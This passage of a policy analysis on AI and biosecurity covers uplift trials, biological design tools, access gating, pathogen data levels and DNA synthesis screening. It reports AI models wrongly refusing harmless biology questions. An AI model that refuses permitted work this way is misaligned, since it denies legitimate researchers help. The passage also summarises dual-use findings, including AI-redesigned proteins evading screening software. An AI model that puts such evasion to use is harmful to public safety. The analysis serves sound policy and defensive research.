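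The same review reports that the best model working alone scored 43.8% in an earlier study. The two studies probably used different models, but the gap suggests that novices miss some of the information a model can provide, perhaps because they don't know what to ask or which answer to believe.

The laboratory trial found no such gain, but only nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks, which makes the result imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the novices' chances of success by three-quarters or more than doubled them. The trial is decent evidence against a fivefold gain in the laboratory but not against a doubling.

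Novices with AI models did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among everyone who enrolled. The gain in growing cells was significant among those who stayed to the end. When several differences are tested, one can easily be significant by chance, but the pattern across tasks makes this result somewhat more credible.

The UK's AI Security Institute has found clearer gains in protocol writing, a task that falls between answering questions and doing experiments. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The institute tested this in a real laboratory. It also found that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory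 tasks. That alone doesn't establish uplift, since most of the internet-only novices who stayed to the end of the February trial also grew cells.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 systems over two years. The best models beat the institute's expert baseline by up to 60% on open-ended questions, and were up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. They still struggled to design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). The institute cautioned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real work.

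Developers have mostly tested how much their models help people plan. In a test reported in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had people draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 63% on average, against 25% for those with only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold, and released it with stricter safeguards. The groups were small, and nobody tried to carry out a plan.

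All these results are for models from 2025 or earlier, so the laboratory trial may understate what novices can do with newer models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a later analysis that argues people exaggerate the practical barriers and found that current models could accurately guide a user through recreating poliovirus. That finding is about the quality of the advice, whereas the trial tested whether novices could act on such advice.

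### People with some training

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with university-level training in biology could benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Junior researchers have already carried out successful gene-editing experiments with the help of an AI agent. Organised groups can also pool their skills and equipment, while states gain relatively less because they already have experts.

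This is a problem for vetting, because a biology graduate with a university post is much more likely than a novice to pass a host's checks. The people who gain most from a model may therefore be the ones vetting is least likely to stop. Vetting would be more effective against a capable person with no institution, or a small group that couldn't produce a plausible project.

Automation could reduce the need for laboratory skill. In one experiment, a two-armed robot grew cells about as well as people did by hand. In others, a language model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly. If such machines become cheap and common, the February trial will be a poor guide to what novices can achieve. For now, most people would have to go through an institution to use one of these machines.

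### What biological AI tools add

A general model mostly helps people do what experts can already do, while a biological AI tool might help an expert make something new. The concern with biological tools is therefore more about how bad an attack could be than how many people could attempt one.

The most striking result so far is the set of bacteria-infecting viruses that researchers designed with the Evo models. Sixteen of them worked, though other researchers found that Evo 2's viable designs stayed fairly close to known sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that no published study has yet described a new human pathogen that was designed with AI and then tested. To be dangerous, a new virus would also have to infect people, spread and make them ill.

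Nobody appears to have run a randomised trial of uplift from these tools, and one would be hard to design because the relevant users are experts and the task would have to be harmless. The case for gating the tools therefore rests more on what they might do than on measured uplift. Vetting would also stop fairly few of their dangerous users, because a design is of little use without the skills to do the laboratory work, and people with those skills will often have jobs that get them through the checks.

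### The sceptical case of 2024

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, published in December 2024, concluded that the evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biology. That was a fair reading at the time. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, three groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, but the exercise had no comparison group using only the internet.

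Later studies added a control group. In an exercise with 45 people, RAND found that groups with a language model did not write significantly better attack plans than groups without one. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 undergraduates and found no significant gain from GPT-4. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not give the sample size. The contractor Gryphon Scientific was involved in all three studies.

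The paper's lead author worked at Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that sells language models, and another author worked at Mistral AI, which publishes open weights. Both companies had an interest in the conclusion, though most of the other authors were at universities or the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

Later results have superseded the claim that language models add nothing meaningful to what people can find on the internet, at least for written and computer-based tasks. The authors also knew of no experiment linking access to information with later steps in an attack, but the February trial now tests that link for some of the laboratory work. Their description of biological tools as brittle is less convincing now that researchers have made working viruses from AI designs. But their point that laboratory skill is a formidable barrier still fits the best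 trial available.

They also argued that information is only one step in an attack, so better information may not make attacks much more likely. But if every step must succeed, raising the chance of one step raises the chance of the whole attack by the same proportion. Suppose an attack takes four steps, with chances of success of 20%, 5%, 10% and 10%. The chance of completing all four is 1 in 10,000. If a model raises the 5% to 17%, that chance rises to about 1 in 2,900, even though the other steps are as hard as before.

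That calculation assumes that the steps are independent. But people who can plan an attack only with a model's help are probably worse than average in the laboratory, so the overall risk would rise by less than calculated. The absolute risk from each person would also remain small, which matters when weighing it against the cost of vetting thousands of honest scientists.

### What MI5 and Anthropic have seen

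In his annual speech on 13 October 2026, Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons, perhaps with pathogens that have never existed before. No misuse of AI worried him more, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). AFP's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) also reported the warning. EconoTimes reports that McCallum also said what he feared had not yet happened.

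McCallum sees intelligence that outside researchers don't, so his concern deserves some weight. But an unlikely threat can still be the greatest concern if it would be severe enough. MI5 has caught potential attackers using AI in more ordinary ways, to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. This year MI5 set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on the AI Security Institute's expertise.

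In September, Anthropic reported five cases in which people had used Claude for biological work with potential weapons applications between December 2025 and August 2026. It did not claim that any of these users intended harm. Five cases is very few for a service that size, but the count includes only those the company noticed and chose to report. It is also unclear from this count how many of the users a vetting scheme would have kept out, since a genuine scientist might do the same work.

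### What pathogen rules cost American research

The best evidence on how much pathogen controls hinder research comes from the United States, which tightened its select agent rules after the anthrax letters. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared publications on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus with publications on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules don't cover.

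The numbers of papers and authors grew after 2002, and more institutions worked together. But the funding spent per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold. Authors also left the field faster than before, which did not happen in research on *Klebsiella*.

The rules probably account for only part of the rise in cost. The government spent much more on biodefence after the letters, and some of the money went on buildings and equipment that would not lead to papers for years. Even so, a doubling of costs would be a heavy burden if security rules caused most of it.

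Some holders give up what they hold rather than bear such burdens. In October 2001, Iowa State University destroyed its decades-old collection of anthrax strains rather than keep guarding it, and investigators lost material that might have helped them trace the anthrax letters. A university group that runs a biological AI tool for outside scientists might similarly close it if the law required the group to check users.

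The American figures don't transfer directly to AI users. Much of the cost of pathogen security comes from measures each laboratory must take, such as alarms, inventories and staff clearance, while an AI user would mainly have to fill in a form and wait. The burden per person should be far smaller, but it would fall on many more people.

### Wrongful refusals and slower defences

Safety filters already block some harmless biology questions. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* describes a test of chatbots on 73 harmless science questions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly blocked three, which were about storing protein samples and growing bacteria. That is 4%, but many of the questions had nothing to do with biology, so the rate for biologists would presumably be higher.

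The same study found that ChatGPT gave no figures in its text for more than half of the questions, and interpreted this as excessive moderation. That interpretation seems doubtful, because the questions deliberately did not ask for figures, and an answer can be short for reasons unrelated to safety.

Vetting would ease this problem where the host would otherwise refuse everyone, because some biologists would get answers they couldn't get before. Most of the companies' trusted access programmes work this way, which is probably why scientists have an incentive to join them. But a law that extended vetting to questions that models now answer freely would make the problem worse, because it would only take answers away.

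If a host wrongly refuses a researcher access, the researcher may also switch to an open-weight model. The host then cannot monitor the work, and the researcher may get worse answers.

Defensive research is especially vulnerable to gating because it uses the same knowledge as an attack. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) cites a Google DeepMind researcher's remark that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". During the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists used protein language models to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Gating that kept such predictions from attackers would also have to give those scientists access quickly.

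Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab could lose a lot if gating restricted its access to models. According to the Cabinet Office, OpenAI's £100 million contribution consists of computing, model credits and trusted access, so the lab could not spend it elsewhere if access stopped. Google DeepMind has said only that it will "look to provide" trusted access to its leading models. Delays in access would matter most in an outbreak. In January 2021, Covid was killing more than 1,000 people a day in the UK, and delaying an effective vaccine by even a few days then could cause as many deaths as a serious attack.

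### When a gate would be worth the cost

In the earlier example, 20,000 of a service's million users want restricted answers, and vetting wrongly refuses 200 honest people. If each applicant spends two hours on the application and each person wrongly refused loses a month's work, the total loss is about 41 years of working time, or roughly £2.5 million at £60,000 a year.

British officials value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so preventing an attack that killed 1,000 people would be worth about £2 billion. If the £2.5 million were an annual cost, the gate would break even if it prevented one such attack every 800 years. If the yearly risk of such an attack were 1%, the gate would have to cut that risk by an eighth to break even. If the risk were 0.1%, even a gate that prevented every such attack would cost more than it saved.

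The calculation leaves out the host's costs and the value of any lost discoveries, but it suggests that a narrow gate could be worthwhile even if it prevented very little. On the same assumptions, a broad gate that vetted all million users would cost about £120 million a year and would have to prevent one such attack about every 16 years to be worthwhile.

Waiting for approval could cost more than filling in the forms. If the scheme copied Part 7's 30-day wait, and each of the 20,000 applicants lost a tenth of that month's work, the delay would cost about £10 million a year. Quick decisions would therefore save more than a shorter form. Defensive laboratories would also need approval before an outbreak.

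The benefit of restricting a model depends on what a rejected person can use instead. The trials compared language models with the internet alone, but someone who fails a host's checks can also download an open-weight model. The relevant uplift is therefore the difference between the restricted model and the best open one. Open models have followed closed ones so quickly that they have probably caught up with those in the February laboratory trial. If so, restricting the trial's models now would prevent almost nothing, however much they help compared with the internet.

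Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed. A better trial would make this choice easier. It would give people with some biological training harmless laboratory tasks, and compare those using a host's restricted model with those using the best open model. If the two groups did equally well, vetting the host's users would have little benefit.

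## Controlling pathogen data and synthetic DNA instead

A model has to learn about viruses from data, and a virus designed with a model can't infect anybody until someone makes it. A government that can't control who has the model could therefore try to control the data used to train it, or the synthetic DNA that people order after using it.

### Five levels of pathogen data

More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on biological data around the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference, the 1975 meeting where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in Science, proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels. A dataset's level would depend on what a model could learn from it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes which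 data would fall into each level.

| Level | What a model could learn | Example | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | A yeast genome | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Virus genomes and protein structures | Managed, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics infect new hosts, survive outdoors or escape detection | Measurements of how well a virus binds to different animals' tissue | Users with accredited identities |
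| 3 | How viruses from families that infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Transmission rates of different variants in animal studies | Approval of each use, on secure systems |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural forms | Measurements on variants with enhanced transmission | Screening in advance, on secure systems |

Most biological data would stay at level 0, with no restrictions. Level 1 would cover a lot of data, including new genomes of common cold viruses and tomato viruses, but its controls are fairly light. Virologists already accept similar controls on GISAID, the database through which laboratories shared millions of Covid genomes. It requires users to identify themselves and agree to terms.

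For levels 3 and 4, Bloomfield and colleagues want "trusted research environments". A scientist sends code to the computers that hold the data and gets back only checked results. Researchers in England already study patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. For the most hazardous data, the operator would also stop users from taking away the weights of any model they trained there. Nobody has yet run such an environment for large-scale AI training, which would need far more computing power than most health research.

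The restrictions would apply only to data that laboratories produce in future. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explains that nobody can recall high-risk data once they are on the open web. This would exempt a lot of data, including the genomes of most known human viruses, which are already public. But the US National Academies' report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* found that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026). Much of the data that levels 3 and 4 would cover may therefore not exist yet.

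### Does withholding data weaken a model?

The evidence so far comes from two models. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left viral proteins out of its training data, and the model did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2, whose training data was also filtered, was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses.

When some of the same researchers trained Evo 2 further on the human viruses left out of its original training data, it became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and which Covid variants would escape immunity. This supports the idea that data matter, but it also shows the scheme's weakness, since anyone can still download those genomes and do the same.

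All of this evidence concerns sequences, which are mostly level 1 data. The strictest controls would fall on functional data, meaning measurements of what a virus with a given sequence does. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs such measurements to predict traits like transmissibility, because cells and bodies are too complicated to predict these traits from the genome alone. They acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revising if such models generalise well enough. The case for data controls is therefore weakest for the levels that would burden scientists the most. Training the same model with and without a functional dataset would test the assumption directly, though the experimenters would have to keep the stronger version secure.

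### Are data easier to hold than weights?

New data are under better control at first than most model weights, because they start in one laboratory, whose staff know who produced them and where they are. They are also harder to replace than a small model, because repeating a set of virus experiments takes a laboratory, skilled staff and often the virus itself.

A secure environment could keep outsiders out and log each use. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest planting decoy records that no legitimate project would need, so that opening one sets off an alarm, a safeguard with no equivalent in a laboratory freezer.

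Leaked data are no easier to recover than leaked model weights, and they may be easier to smuggle out. Suppose a laboratory measures the effect of every possible change of one amino acid in a stretch of viral protein 200 amino acids long. Each can be replaced by 19 others, so the results fill 3,800 rows of a spreadsheet, which would fit in an email. Limits on outgoing data that might protect a huge frontier model would not stop a file that small.

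Scientists also do experiments to publish the results. If a paper lists the five changes that most increased transmission, a reader may not need the other 3,795 rows of data. Data controls would work best where a model needs thousands of measurements to find a pattern that no single paper shows.

### Outbreaks and open science

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the most serious practical objection. The first genome of the virus, sequenced by Chinese scientists, became public on 10 January 2020, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how the virus's spike protein binds to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using the results to design vaccines before the World Health Organization (WHO) called the outbreak a pandemic in March. The scheme might have put many of the spike protein studies at level 3 or 4.

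Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But someone has to decide that an outbreak is significant, and in January 2020 nobody knew how far the new coronavirus would spread. Even an exception triggered automatically by the WHO's declaration of an international emergency would have started on 30 January, 20 days after the genome was published. The genome would probably have been level 1 data, so registered scientists could have downloaded it at once, but the delay would have affected the functional studies. It would be safer to leave data on a newly discovered human virus open until a panel decides to restrict them, although by then some of the data could not be recalled.

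The scheme also goes against how scientists normally work. American guidance encourages federally funded researchers to put their data in open repositories, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), but it makes an exception to protect privacy and sensitive data. Restricting some virology data would extend that exception. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) points out that university promotion committees reward open code and weights, and few would give credit for a tool released under managed access. A virologist who restricted access to a dataset might also get little credit for it.

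The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already restricts access to individuals' genetic data, and its committees can take months to answer a request. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose deadlines and a right of appeal to a neutral body, which is more generous than the right a microbiologist has under Part 7. They would also have an independent Pathogen Data Board write rules clear enough for a scientist to classify an experiment before starting it. The rules would bind private laboratories as well as government-funded ones.

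Open science might gain in return, because developers can publish a model's weights with less worry if people can't get the data they would need to make it dangerous. This only works for abilities that depend on new data, and only if other countries with large virology laboratories adopt similar rules.

### How suppliers screen DNA orders

A biologist who needs a gene can type its sequence into a supplier's website and receive the DNA by post. Private groups began developing software to check such orders in the mid-2000s, after scientists made poliovirus from its published sequence (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Most suppliers now belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to check both the sequence and the customer (Transformer, *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*).

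British suppliers also have official advice, the *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in 2024. Suppose the university in the earlier example, which notified the Home Office before acquiring chikungunya virus, orders one of the virus's genes, 1,500 nucleotides (letters of DNA or RNA) long.

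The supplier first asks for the university's name and address, who is authorised to order, and what the order is for. It also asks for at least one more piece of evidence, such as the name of the university's biosafety officer or the researcher's publications. Software then compares the order with known sequences, 50 nucleotides at a time. A gene of this length contains 1,451 overlapping stretches of 50. If a stretch matches a regulated organism better than anything else, and no unregulated organism shares it, the supplier treats it as a "sequence of concern" and asks more questions.

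Chikungunya is on Schedule 5, so the supplier should also ask for proof that the university has notified the Home Office under Part 7. The Act doesn't provide for a certificate, so the university would presumably send a copy of its notice or the Home Office's reply. Asking for this proof may go further than the law requires, because a single gene that can't produce a virus or make another organism more harmful appears to fall outside Schedule 5. If the answers don't satisfy the supplier, it should report the order to the Metropolitan Police.

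The request for proof helps fill a gap in Part 7, which depends on laboratories reporting themselves. A laboratory that had never heard of the Act would learn about it when it tried to order the DNA, and one that was hiding would have to explain itself to a supplier. DSIT also wants makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, to check their buyers and build in sequence screening.

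### Will Britain make screening compulsory?

All of this is voluntary. In a policy paper on engineering biology, the UK government said that wider access to synthetic DNA "may present a small increase in biosecurity risk", which does not make an urgent case for a law. Ministers have since shown more interest. In December 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published a cost-benefit analysis of screening in the UK, and DSIT invited it to present the work to officials and advisers, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Vallance, 2026, *Genetics*).

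In its July 2026 progress report, the UK government promised to decide within a year whether to make the screening guidance a legal requirement. Officials had surveyed how widely suppliers and users follow it, but the report gives no results. A law would place little burden on suppliers if nearly all of them already comply, and it would catch the few that don't. If many don't comply, the law would do more good but meet more resistance.

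The Bloomberg story of 13 August, in The Star, goes a little further. According to an unnamed source, one option under discussion would require laboratories that make DNA to check that their customers are legitimate and report worrying orders to the authorities. On the record, a government spokesperson said only that Britain had been the second country to publish screening guidance and was "not standing still". By then the new prime minister had decided to disband DSIT, so another department will have to take on the work. No bill appears to have followed, and the Cabinet Office's October announcement of the AI Biosecurity Lab doesn't mention screening.

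### The American policy of November 2026

The United States has gone further, at least for publicly funded scientists. Its 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal life sciences funding, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

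NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a US policy that requires anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also test suppliers by acting as an attacker would. Benchtop synthesisers must not run any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

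A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to supervise their staff, similar to the one Part 7 gives the occupier.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a news story in Science, reports other experts' reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but thought its vague wording left gaps a determined attacker could exploit. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University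 worried about the many benchtop machines already in use, which manufacturers may offer to buy back but don't have to.

Bills before Congress would extend screening to everyone. One, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would cover all suppliers selling to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. An open letter in June called for such a law. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, so support was not limited to AI companies, which may well prefer controls on somebody else's product. Responsible manufacturers currently compete with firms that save money by not screening.

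American rules could also affect Britain before Parliament acts. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that conditions on access to the American market may spread screening abroad without a treaty. A British supplier that wants to sell to American universities will need certification, and may find it simplest to screen all its orders the same way.

### How much screening would be enough?

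*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a post by the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets targets for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would meet effective screening about 72% of the time. An attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen would be much more likely to avoid it.

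Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This conflicts with DSIT's guidance, which encourages suppliers that screen to say so on their websites, and with any public register of certified suppliers. But honest customers need to know where they may buy. A law that covered every supplier would largely remove the conflict, because attackers could not find a lawful supplier that didn't screen.

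### Designs that the software doesn't recognise

Screening software mainly looks for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in Science that AI protein design tools could rewrite harmful proteins so that the software often missed them. The team worked only on computers and did not make the proteins, so the study didn't establish how many of the redesigned versions would still be harmful. The team warned the software's developers before publishing, and the developers' updated programs caught most of the versions likely to work but still missed some.

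The repair is encouraging because developers could update the software centrally, which they can't do with a model that people have already downloaded. But the repair dealt with the design tools available at the time. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that screening sequences against lists will fail to catch future AI designs. Software would then have to predict what a sequence does, which is much harder than finding the most similar known sequence.

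Google DeepMind has tried another approach, a hidden mark in AI-generated proteins that doesn't impair their function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes this system, SynthID Bio, as a proof of concept. A supplier that found the mark would know the design came from a participating tool. But an attacker could use a tool that adds no mark, so a missing mark would prove nothing. Marks might be more useful for clearing legitimate orders quickly than for catching dangerous ones.

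### Controlling the physical steps

The strongest argument for synthesis screening is that a supplier can stop an order whether the design came from a hosted model, an open one or a textbook. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that mandatory screening could reduce existing biological risks as well as new ones from AI tools.

DNA suppliers resemble the occupiers of laboratories more closely than AI hosts do. A supplier has premises that an inspector can visit, knows the delivery address, and keeps the product until it decides to ship. An inspector can test the supplier by placing a dangerous-looking order under a false name. The supplier also has time to ask questions, because customers who already expect to wait days for a parcel will tolerate a delay more readily than chatbot users will.

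But synthesis is only one route to a weapon. Screening would not have stopped the Southport attacker from making crude ricin, since he needed no synthetic DNA. It also does nothing about pathogens taken from nature or a laboratory freezer, and Gronvall notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. An insider at a respected laboratory could pass a DNA supplier's customer checks, as they could an AI company's. The Federation of American Scientists warns in *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) that oversight of synthesis lacks the enforcement capacity to keep up with falling technical barriers.

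These gaps matter less for the attacks people most fear from AI. An attacker can't find a newly designed virus in nature or steal it from a freezer, and will usually need synthetic DNA to make it. Screening is therefore most relevant to the designs that biological tools might produce, but its software is also most likely to miss those designs. The software works better on older threats, but attackers have more ways to obtain those without ordering DNA. Gronvall calls screening necessary but only one measure among many, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in both deliberate and natural outbreaks.
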